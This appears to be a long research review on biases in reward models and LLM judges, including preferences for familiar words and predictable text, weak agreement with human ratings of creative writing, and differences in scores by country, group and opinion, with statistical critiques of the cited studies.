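Positive words are more common in English, which seems to explain much of the preference for common words when the question asks for the best thing. It does not explain the preference when the question asks for the worst. Some reward models therefore do have this bias, but it depends on the question. Rare words can still score well, and "felicity" and "sonder" were both among one model's highest-scoring replies.

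Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models inherit the preference for common words from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar inheritance. Reward models built on Llama score words about agency and communion (roughly, achievement and relationships) differently from those built on Gemma, and the underlying language models' probabilities differ in the same way. If familiarity bias comes partly from the language models, recruiting different raters might not remove it.

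### "Familiar knowledge bias" in judge models

An earlier paper, *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), identified six types of bias from the mistakes of LLM judges. One of them, "familiar knowledge bias", concerns knowledge more than wording. Judges with this bias prefer responses that describe commonly known facts or idioms over responses that answer the question.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what someone means by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The correct response explains that the person did not start a conversation, so the awkwardness remained. The incorrect response says the person made an effort to talk, which fits the familiar idiom "break the ice" but reverses the speaker's meaning.

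Park and colleagues' test has only 12 questions of this type, each shown in both orders. GPT-4o chose the correct response 95.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 45.8% and Auto-J, a model trained as a judge, 20.8%. Two of the reward models got 11 of the 12 right, while Starling-RM-34B got six and Eurus-RM-7B got four.

Park and colleagues also built 8,504 training pairs in which the worse response has errors but an appealing style. Adding them to the training of one reward model, FsfairX, raised its accuracy across all six types from 71.3% to 77.5%. On the 12 familiar-knowledge questions, however, its correct answers fell from 11 to seven. Twelve questions are too few to establish how common the problem is, but the drop suggests that training that reduces some biases may not help with this one.

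Zhou and colleagues argue that "familiar knowledge bias" is not a bias. They use the word only when an irrelevant feature changes the verdict while the quality of the responses stays the same. A judge that misreads the sentence about the ice makes a mistake through lack of knowledge or poor reasoning. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, therefore leaves this type out, so its results neither confirm nor refute Park and colleagues' finding.

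JudgeBiasBench shows how easily other features change a score. For most of its 12 bias types, Zhou and colleagues started with human-labelled pairs and used a language model to add a feature, such as attractive formatting, to the worse response and remove it from the better one. They then measured the reversal rate, the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. Across the bias types that apply to reward models, seven of these models had reversal rates from 11.4% to 26.6%. Formatting alone reversed between 20% and 50% of correct verdicts. Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted this weakness poorly. Two reward models with accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1% had reversal rates of 11.4% and 23.3%.

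The tests for race and gender are the closest to cultural content. Zhou and colleagues put a sentence such as "I am black" before the better response and left the worse one unchanged. The race cues reversed 18% to 55% of the reward models' correct rankings, and the gender cues reversed 15% to 35%. These figures are hard to interpret because a sentence about the writer's identity is out of place in most answers, and a reward model might lower the score for any irrelevant opening.

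### Training and the taste for predictable stories

If preference training teaches a model to write familiar text, it might also teach the model to favour familiar text when acting as a judge. There is some evidence of this bias in fully trained models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written stories and reported that the LLM judge was strongly biased towards the style typical of AI text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested whether training produces this bias, by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models from the base model through each stage of post-training.

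Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured each story's surprise, its average negative log-probability per token. Lower surprise means more predictable text. Post-training reduced surprise by 7.0% to 9.2% for OLMo-2 and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr when measured with the base model of the other family.

The same versions then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked each version which story was better and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, averaged over both display orders. They estimated how much this probability changed with surprise, holding length fixed. In the table, a negative number means the judge leaned towards the more predictable story.

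| Judge, in percentage points per nat | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −5.7 | −4.8 | −6.4 | −6.9 |
| Zephyr | +2.4 | +2.3 | +7.6 | no such stage |

OLMo-2 leaned slightly towards predictable stories before any post-training, and the lean hardly grew. It went from −5.7 to −6.9 percentage points per nat, and the average pair of stories differed by only 0.40 nats for its judges, so the change amounts to about half a percentage point. Zephyr moved towards less predictable stories. The uncertainty is considerable because the study used only ten prompts. The upper bound on growth towards predictable stories was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most, so OLMo-2's initial lean could have doubled undetected.

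Zhang and colleagues' weights of 0.57 and 0.65 correspond to roughly 14 to 16 points per nat when two responses are otherwise evenly matched. Even at its largest, the judges' lean is less than half of that, though one study used helpfulness ratings and the other used short stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested small LLM judges, not classifier-based reward models. The two findings are compatible, because raters may favour typical text, and training on their choices may change what a model writes without much changing how it compares two stories.

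The wording of the question mattered more than the training stage. As a check, each judge compared intact stories with copies whose words were in random order. Every version chose the intact story at least 88% of the time when asked which was better. All the trained versions failed this check when asked which was "more creative", and Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Similar models can therefore give an unusual story a low score or nonsense a high score when the questions differ only slightly.

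### From predictable wording to familiar subjects

A preference for predictable text would matter here only if it lowered scores for unfamiliar subjects, and none of this evidence isolates the effect of subject. A story's log-probability depends on its setting and characters, but also on its grammar, its style and whether its plot makes sense.

Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when they tried to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story had no measurable effect. Raising the temperature increased surprise by 0.77 nats but made the stories worse. The researchers rated four of these stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and gave each of the ordinary versions a 5. One story contradicts itself within a few lines about whether a river is on the map. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in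 surprise, and two of the four less predictable ones they read scored 1 and 2. A judge would be right to give such incoherent stories low marks.

A rough calculation suggests how much an unfamiliar setting alone could lower a story's win rate. Suppose that a base model assigns "Paris" 100 times the probability of "Ouagadougou" at the point where a 300-token story names its setting. The difference is 4.6 nats, or 0.015 per token. With a weight of 0.57, the Paris story would win only 50.2% of comparisons. If the Ouagadougou story contained 20 equally improbable words, such as names and dishes, the Paris story would win about 54%.

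In a one-word answer, the same name is the entire response. If that name is a single token, the formula implies that the familiar answer would win 93% of the time. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that the bias could matter more for short answers, such as the name of a historical figure, than for long stories.

Some evidence suggests that models favour familiar subjects when answering questions. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) changed only the content of the options in multiple-choice questions and found that models were less likely to choose the right answer when a wrong one was popular. But these models were choosing answers themselves, not scoring the quality of someone else's.

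A base model's probabilities also measure what is common in its training text, which may differ from what is familiar to a particular rater. Ouagadougou is rare in English text but familiar to people who live there. Zhang and colleagues estimated one weight for all raters together, so their result cannot show whether people from Burkina Faso would share the preference for Paris. Testing this would require raters from both places to compare pairs that differ only in setting.

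## Creative writing: do reward models agree with readers?

A low score for a story set in Ouagadougou means little if the reward model cannot tell good stories from poor ones in general. Two experiments compared reward scores with people's judgements of creative and other open-ended writing, and both found weak agreement. In the second, agreement was lower for similar or disputed responses, although much of that drop may be a statistical effect.

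### Pairs matched for correctness

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Both texts in a pair answer the same prompt, and the researchers tried to match them for grammar, factual accuracy and length so that preferences between them would depend on creativity, style and emotional effect. The prompts cover eight genres, from poetry and fiction to advertisements and meeting minutes. One asks for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, and another for a story about a noisy upstairs neighbour.

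Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had bad grammar, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt. Annotators then scored responses from 0 to 3. A response earned 3 if it was original and good enough to publish, 2 if it was competent but predictable, 1 if it followed a rigid template and 0 if it was unusable. A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart.

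Only 11 people scored the texts. Four native or near-native English speakers scored the English texts, and seven native Mandarin speakers scored the Chinese ones. They came from a professional annotation service, passed a test in critiquing creative texts and took eight hours of training, which included discussing their disagreements over practice examples. The training should have made their scores more consistent, but it also taught them all to mark down predictable writing. Ordinary readers may well like familiar text, so they might choose differently.

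The matching was also incomplete. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. The rejected English texts had an average score of 1.6, and texts with faults such as awkward word choice or a subheading on every paragraph could score 1. Some pairs therefore still differed in basic competence, which should have made the test easier.

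| Model | Type | English | Chinese | Lowest and highest genre result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% | 18.2–61.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% | 44.8–78.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | Classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% | 38.5–65.2% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | Classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% | 21.7–81.8% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% | 27.3–64.8% |
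| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% | 45.7–90.0% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% | 56.1–92.0% |
| Average of 14 LLM judges | Prompted only | 55.5% | 52.0% | 17.4–80.2% |

The four classifier-based reward models gave the annotators' preferred text the higher score 52.7% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. This average needs caution because the English results for AceMath and the larger Skywork model are identical in all eight genres. That is probably a copying error, so at least one of the two 46.8% figures is doubtful. AceMath is also a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect its scores to track the quality of creative writing. RM-Mistral did clearly better than chance in English, at 62.6%. With 1,200 pairs, random choices would score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of attempts.

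The 81.8% accuracy that Ying and colleagues' abstract gives for generative reward models is the best model's English result. The three models average 64.6% across both languages. Ying and colleagues suggest that these models outperform classifiers because they reason before giving a verdict, but their other results make this doubtful. Two generative models of the same size that both reason first scored 56.8% and 81.8% in English. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that they only prompted as a judge, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. The training data or the underlying language model may matter more than the reasoning. The best of the LLM judges, all from 2025 or earlier, were Doubao 1.5 Pro in English, at 68.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Chinese, at 62.7%.

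### Differences between genres and languages

Accuracy varied widely by genre, which Ying and colleagues take as a sign that the models rely on superficial features of each genre. Some of the variation is probably chance. The larger Skywork model scored 81.8% on Chinese poetry and AceMath scored 18.2%, but these percentages imply that there were only 11 pairs, of which Skywork got nine right and AceMath two. Random guessing on 11 pairs would give a result at least that lopsided about one time in 15, and the reward models have 112 genre results in total.

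Other differences are harder to attribute to chance because judges from six companies share them. On Chinese promotional writing, which includes advertisements, speeches and social media posts, all 14 LLM judges disagreed with the annotators more often than they agreed, with accuracies from 28.0% to 47.5%. The percentages imply that the judges were tested on more than 100 pairs. On the same genre in English, 12 of the 14 scored above 50%. The judges seem to share a taste in promotional writing that differs from that of the Chinese annotators.

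On fiction, 13 of the 14 judges agreed with the annotators more often in Chinese than in English, the opposite of what one would expect if models trained mostly on English text had learned English-speaking readers' taste. The four classifiers averaged 53.1% accuracy in Chinese and 52.3% in English. Ying and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the overall language gaps and suspect that the gaps come from imbalances in each model's training data.

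This comparison also can't isolate the effect of culture. The Chinese and English halves have different annotators and partly different prompts, because the researchers adapted the Chinese prompts to Mandarin writing conventions. A separate bilingual team checked a sample of pairs to verify that both groups applied the scale in the same way. But with four annotators on one side and seven on the other, the habits of one or two people could affect the results for a whole genre.

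### Twenty-five opinions on every response

The second experiment involved more people. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compiled Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended prompts from real conversations in WildChat. They chose 50 prompts for a study of human ratings. For each prompt, they grouped responses from many models by similarity and took one response from each of 15 groups, so that raters would see a varied set.

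Raters scored each of the resulting 750 responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality, with 25 ratings per response. They also compared 500 pairs of responses, with 25 judgements per pair, and could state a strong or weak preference or call the two similar. The 2,296 raters were recruited through the site Prolific, and all spoke English as their first language. Of these raters, 69% were White and about 85% were American, British or Canadian, so the average ratings mostly reflect the opinions of people from those three countries.

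Jiang and colleagues used Spearman correlations to compare these ratings with the scores of six reward models. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two measures put the responses in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows the correlation for all 750 responses and for the 598 whose average ratings were not unusually high or low. For pairs, it compares the difference between two reward scores with the difference between the human judgements, both for the 95% of pairs that raters most often called similar and for the 60% most often called similar.

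| Reward model | All 750 responses | 598 similar responses | 95% most similar pairs | 60% most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B v0.2 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B, first version | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
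| Average | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The third row shows the reward model that NoveltyBench uses for its quality scores. Its correlation of 0.39 means it ranks responses roughly correctly on average but gets many individual ones wrong.

The figures for all 750 responses also combine 50 prompts, so they depend partly on whether a reward model scores different prompts on a common scale. The pairs don't have this problem because both responses answer the same prompt. But agreement was lower on the pairs for every reward model except Nemotron, so the lack of a common scale can't be the main reason for the weak agreement.

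Jiang and colleagues found that perplexity, a simpler measure, predicted the human ratings about as well as the reward models did. A response has low perplexity when a language model can predict its text well. Averaged over 56 language models, low perplexity had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, compared with 0.33 for the reward models. On all 500 pairs, low perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.40 for the best reward model. These results are consistent with a familiarity bias among raters, although predictable responses may also be better written.

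Reward models also agreed less with readers on responses that divided the raters. Jiang and colleagues ranked the responses by entropy, which is highest when ratings spread evenly over the five options. The reward models' average correlation was 0.29 for the 120 most disputed responses, 0.18 for the top 60 and −0.07 for the top 30, though the last figure is very uncertain with so few responses. The size of the drop depends on how disagreement is defined. When the researchers instead ranked responses by the share of raters outside the largest group, the correlations stayed between 0.32 and 0.38, about the same as for the full set.

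### Why similar responses lower the correlation

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models align less well with people when responses are similar in quality. However, keeping only similar responses lowers the correlation for any imperfect scorer, even an unbiased one. Statisticians call this range restriction. A bathroom scale that is off by up to two kilograms would rank a random crowd by weight fairly well but would do badly with boxers from a single weight class. The scale is just as accurate for the boxers, but the differences between their weights are small compared with its errors.

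Suppose a reward score equals the human rating plus a random error that is equally large for every response. Let $r$ be the correlation over all responses, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of the human ratings after selection divided by the standard deviation before it. The new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

If the selection halves the spread of the ratings, a correlation of 0.33 falls to 0.17, although the scorer has not changed.

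A rough calculation suggests that this effect explains most of the drop from 0.33 to 0.21. The rule that left 598 responses removes any response whose average rating is more than half an interquartile range above the upper quartile or below the lower one. If the average ratings followed a bell curve, this rule would remove 18% of responses, close to the actual 20%, and reduce the standard deviation by 31%. That reduction alone would lower the correlation to about 0.23. The same calculation explains less of the drop under a milder version of the rule, where it gives 0.30 but the actual correlation was 0.24. A few responses with very low ratings could account for that gap, because removing them narrows the range more than a bell curve implies.

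Over the same selection, the correlation also fell for the other scorers, from 0.43 to 0.28 for GPT-4o as a judge and from 0.36 to 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity. Range restriction would lower all of these correlations, whereas a flaw in how developers train reward models would not obviously affect the one for perplexity.

Jiang and colleagues tried ten ways of selecting similar responses to check whether their result depended on the method, but none corrects for the narrower range of ratings. When they picked the most similar 40% of responses from the whole collection, the reward models' correlation fell from 0.33 to between 0.10 and 0.16. When they picked the most similar 40% within each prompt, it stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. The second method keeps the differences between prompts, so the overall range of ratings can stay wide. The correlation therefore fell most where the selection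 narrowed the range most. This supports the statistical explanation but does not prove it, because the differences between prompts could also hide poor agreement within each one.

Range restriction affects the disputed responses too. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, the average must be close to 3, so highly disputed responses almost always have similar averages. Those averages are also less reliable, because another 25 people could easily have produced slightly different ones.

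Correlation is also a flawed test of Jiang and colleagues' concern that reward models give clearly different scores to responses that people like equally. If several responses were equally good, the small differences between their average ratings would be due to chance, and even a perfect scorer could not predict them. A more direct test would compare the variation in reward scores among responses with nearly equal ratings to the variation overall. The 25 ratings per response would also allow a test of range restriction. One could use the average of 12 raters in place of the reward score and correlate it with the average of the other 13. If that correlation fell by a similar proportion on the same selections, the drop in the reward models' correlation would not be evidence of a problem specific to them.

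### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim in Jiang and colleagues' paper is that language models repeat themselves and each other. In one example, 25 models' metaphors about time formed two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues' *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* disputed three of the results behind this claim.

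First, Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones instead of two groups. In 2,150 of the original responses, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. Second, they argued that the original baseline was too low because Jiang and colleagues had compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs exceeded the original threshold for high similarity. The original pairs still exceeded it two to three times as often, so some repetition remained. Third, they disputed the conclusion that the remedy must come from training, since simple changes to the prompt made responses more varied by their measures.

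These objections do not concern the human ratings or their correlation with reward scores. Schaeffer and colleagues reused model responses to the 50 prompts from the rating study but did not reanalyse the ratings. Their criticism therefore does not weaken the rating results or settle the question of range restriction.

### Reddit votes as a measure of quality

If general reward models are weak judges of fiction, one remedy is to train a model on readers' reactions to stories. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov did this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), using LitBench, a dataset of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to shared prompts. In each of 21,000 training pairs, the story with more votes counts as the better one. Their 32-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 pairs held out from training.

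That is far above the 52.7% for classifiers on WritingPreferenceBench. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the stories and the standard of quality differ, and LitBench selects pairs partly by the difference in their votes. Still, the result suggests that reward models can learn a group's taste in stories from enough examples. Skywork's training data included very little creative writing.

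This model learned the taste of the Reddit users who voted. Votes also depend on when a story appeared and how many people saw it. LitBench filters for posting time, but Ying and colleagues still criticise it for mixing preference with popularity and timing.

Raychev and colleagues then used this reward model as the reference for the rest of their study, both to label training data for smaller judges and to rank the story-writing models that those judges trained. They state that it is a learned reference, not an established measure of human writing quality. Two of their checks show why this matters. In one setting, 94% of the outputs they examined from a highly rated model began with the same line. In the other check, they compared two training methods, one of which the reference usually ranked higher. When a different language model judged 80 pairs of outputs from the two methods, it preferred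 that method in only 42 pairs (52.5%). That sample is too small to show which judge was right.

### Weak agreement and regional content

These results give little support for using a general reward model's score to measure the quality of an individual story. The score carries some information, and some reward models are clearly better than others. Poor agreement is not inevitable, since the best generative model reached 81.8%, although that figure is for agreement with four trained annotators.

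Weak agreement with readers is a different problem from a penalty on unfamiliar settings, because averaging hundreds of responses in a benchmark largely cancels random errors but not a consistent penalty.

Neither experiment measured such a penalty. Ying and colleagues designed the English prompts to be culturally neutral, without references specific to any one English-speaking culture. They report accuracy by genre and language, and Jiang and colleagues report correlations over the whole set of prompts or selected parts of it. Neither study separates familiar settings from unfamiliar ones. Better agreement between reward models and raters would not have ruled out a penalty either. If raters from the United States, Britain and Canada gave low marks to stories about places they did not know, a reward model that also scored those stories low would agree with them.

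## Scores that change with the country or group named

The most direct way to test for a penalty on unfamiliar places is to change only the country named in a text. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, did this with Starling 7B, an open reward model from 2023. They paired the question "Where are you from?" with the reply "I am from" plus the name of a country, and compared the scores. Replies naming English-speaking Western countries scored higher than those naming countries in the Middle East and Africa. They published the scores as a shaded map, which shows the direction of the gap more clearly than its size.

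Only the name changes, so differences in plot, grammar or style can't explain this result. But people don't use reward models for tasks like this one. A chatbot has no nationality, so every version of the reply is false, and some of the gap may reflect which false reply is most plausible for software that often comes from American companies. The name also makes up nearly the whole reply, so a penalty found here could disappear in a 300-word story that mentions its setting once.

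### A ranking of 181 countries

For a larger test, Ryan and colleagues searched the Reddit forum AskReddit for phrases such as "best country" and "worst country" and kept 554 questions whose answer could be a country. They had ChatGPT write a reply template for each question, such as "{country} has the best flag, in my opinion", and filled in the names of 181 countries and territories. They ranked the countries by reward on each question, reversed the order for negative questions, such as which country people would never want to visit, and averaged each country's ranks.

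The reversal helps control for a reward model that gives low scores to any mention of a particular country. If that country were Somalia, the model would rank it badly on positive questions and well on negative ones, and the two effects would partly cancel. The question "Where are you from?" has no reversal, so the same bias would not be offset there.

The United States ranked second of 181 countries, behind Morocco. The rest of the ranking mixed Western and non-Western countries. Botswana, Senegal and Tunisia were in the top ten, while the United Kingdom was 23rd, Burkina Faso 96th and Germany 117th. However, African countries and territories took eight of the last ten places.

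The average ranks are closer together than these positions suggest. A country with random scores would average 91. The United Kingdom averaged 67.6, so about 67 countries scored higher than it on an average question. North Korea, second from last, averaged 152. A country's score therefore depended heavily on the question, as it should when some questions are about flags and others about food.

Ryan and colleagues compared Starling's ranking of countries with two Gallup polls, each of which asked about 1,000 American adults how favourably they viewed 21 countries. The Spearman correlation was 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll. This agreement is strong, but it does not show that Starling's ranking is specifically American, because the researchers did not compare it with opinions from any other nation, and people in many countries would put Canada above North Korea. The labels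 in Starling's preference data also came from GPT-4, not from American raters.

The chatbot that developers trained with Starling did not reproduce Starling's ranking of countries. When Ryan and colleagues ranked countries by the probability the chatbot assigned to each reply, the result resembled those of other chatbots with the same base model. They suggest that the reward model had little influence on the chatbot's opinions about countries because such opinions rarely came up during training. A benchmark that uses reward scores directly would still be affected by the reward model's bias.

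### Newer reward models and words for people

Starling is three years old, and the most similar tests of newer reward models vary words for people instead of country names. Christian and colleagues asked their ten reward models to score about 7,500 Wikipedia topics as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They compared the results with EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of topics. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

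Christian and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. Words for minorities are common in the offensive responses that raters reject, so a reward model may learn to give the words themselves lower scores. In support of this explanation, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short replies under one reward model when the question asked for the "greatest" thing ever and also when it asked for the "worst". If the score reflected a low opinion of Jewish people, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question. Under this explanation, the low score would come from how often the word appears in rejected responses, and raters would not have to dislike the group or know little about it. A story about a minority might lose points in the same way, but one-word answers are weak evidence for that.

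In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) tested a Skywork reward model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of the person mentioned, and kept the response the same. The model scored the response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. This gap is hard to interpret on its own because preference data do not put different prompts on a common scale.

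However, the gap was larger for responses that the chatbot had written for the white or male prompts, which a constant difference between the two prompts' scores can't explain. The reward model seems to give higher scores to somewhat different answers for different people, so a chatbot trained on its scores could learn to treat them differently. To remove the scale problem, Demir and colleagues swap words such as "he" and "she" in one response and score both versions under the same prompt. A test of regional content could use the same method.

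### Whose opinions do the scores match?

A reward model could score every country's name equally and still favour the opinions of one group. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this with public opinion surveys. For each survey question $q$, the reward model scores every answer option $c$ as if it were a response, and a softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

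$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Elle then compares the shares with the percentages of a group's members who chose each answer. If the $N$ options have a natural order, the alignment on one question is

$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

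Suppose a survey asks how much people trust their neighbours, and a reward model scores the answers "a lot", "some" and "not at all" at 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. To match group X in the table, answers would have to move by 0.58 steps on average. Dividing this by the maximum of two steps gives 0.29, and subtracting that from 1 gives an alignment of 0.71.

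| | A lot | Some | Not at all | Alignment with X | Alignment with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 30% | 40% | 30% | | |
| Group Y | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Scores of 2, 1 and 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. Dividing the scores by ten leaves the order of the answers unchanged but reverses which group the reward model appears to match. Real reward models differ in scale by much more than a factor of ten. In Christian and colleagues' experiment with one-word answers, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from about 3.5 for one Skywork model to less than 0.04 for ArmoRM.

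Elle tested seven open reward models, including Starling, on 493 Pew Research Center questions with answers from 60 groups of Americans. The order of the groups, from best to worst match, was fairly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well. The worst matches included certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

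Elle concludes that reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions. The example above suggests another possible reason for the pattern. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, its shares will be nearly equal, and so closer to the answers of groups whose answers are spread out. People with strong political or religious convictions probably give more uniform answers and would match less well. One could check this by calculating the alignment of an imaginary reward model that gives every option the same score.

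Scale might also help explain why the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of group. On questions from PRISM, a dataset with participants from many countries, alignment with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups with three types of prompt. The first contained a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female." The second told the model to answer as a member of the group, and the third began with a survey question about the trait and its answer. The effects were statistically significant but small (effect sizes from 0.06 to 0.15), and most reward models matched the groups better without the extra text. One likely reason is that classifier-based reward models do not follow instructions as chatbots do, and their preference data probably contain few requests to answer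 as a member of a group.

Elle's tests of stereotypes found no consistent direction of bias across reward models. Two models tended to score stereotyped sentences highest. Three others gave the top score about equally often to a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence, which suggests that they did not interpret the text well enough to show a consistent bias.

These findings all concern opinions. How closely a reward model matches a group's politics, such as Southerners' views on taxes, does not show whether it would score a story set in Ouagadougou fairly. Most of the data date from late 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

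### Agreement with a group's choices

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined nine reward models for differences across nine personal attributes. They used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the responses. For every pair of responses, they checked whether the reward model and the user preferred the same one. They measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of agreement.

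| Attribute | Gap, in percentage points, across nine reward models | Users in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 3 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 8 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 43 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 21 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 20 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 95 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 43 |

The three largest gaps are for attributes with very small groups. Only three participants were Sikh and five were Hindu. Even 150 independent comparisons would leave a standard error of about four points in a group's agreement rate, and repeated choices by the same three people are not independent. The gap between the highest and lowest of ten such rates will be sizeable by chance. Education also has a group of three, but its gaps are modest.

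The result for location is more reliable, because every region included had at least 43 users. The differences were statistically significant for eight of the nine reward models, although the test did not account for many comparisons coming from the same person. Participants also wrote their own prompts and saw different responses, so some regions' pairs may have been harder to predict, for example because the two responses were closer in quality.

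Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven distribution of raters around the world causes these gaps, but they did not test this. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* offers a different explanation for biases in reward models, which is that they come from the base models. In experiments that used different base models and controlled the source and amount of preference data, the base models' biases persisted. The preference data probably matter too. In Li and colleagues' audit, two reward models built on the same Mistral model but trained on different data had location gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points.

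### Scores for answers written in a group's name

Li and colleagues also tested whether a reward model gives higher scores to views associated with certain groups. They took questions from a collection of 710 controversial topics, such as whether to legalise internet gambling. They had language models such as GPT-4o answer in up to 50 words as if they belonged to a particular group. The average scores were −5.30 for answers given as Americans, −5.44 for Asians, −5.47 for Europeans, −5.92 for Africans and −6.10 for Latin Americans. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, the American answer would win about 69% of comparisons with the Latin American answer to the same question.

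A language model wrote these answers as if it were a member of each group, so they may reflect stereotypes. They may also differ in clarity, tone or how often they mention the group. For example, answers from imaginary non-religious people averaged −6.33, the highest average of any religious category but lower than that of any region. Their opinions seem unlikely to explain such a low score, and mentioning religion in the instructions probably changed how the answers were written. The gap between full-time workers and homemakers, 1.24 points, was larger than any gap between regions.

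As a check, Li and colleagues scored public statements about social issues from the CIVICS dataset. Statements from Italy averaged 2.24, Germany 1.83, Turkey 1.48, Canada 0.70 and Australia 0.65. Li and colleagues read this as further evidence of a regional bias that favours Europe. But the low averages for Canada and Australia do not fit Starling's higher scores for English-speaking Western countries. The statements also came from different organisations and differed in content, so the averages can't isolate the effect of the country.

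### Repairing the scores

Li and colleagues propose a repair called Fair Reward Modeling, or FaRM. It fine-tunes an existing reward model on pairs of role-played answers that represent different groups and received very different scores. The training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a_1)-r_\theta(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the two answers' scores together, and the second keeps the model's parameters $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$. The parameters don't change if $\lambda$ is 1, while if $\lambda$ is 0, a model that gives every response the same score is a perfect solution.

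| Reward model | Average agreement gap | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, before | 5.9 points | 94.4 | 40.8 | 49.9 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2B, after | 3.4 points | 88.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 71.1 |
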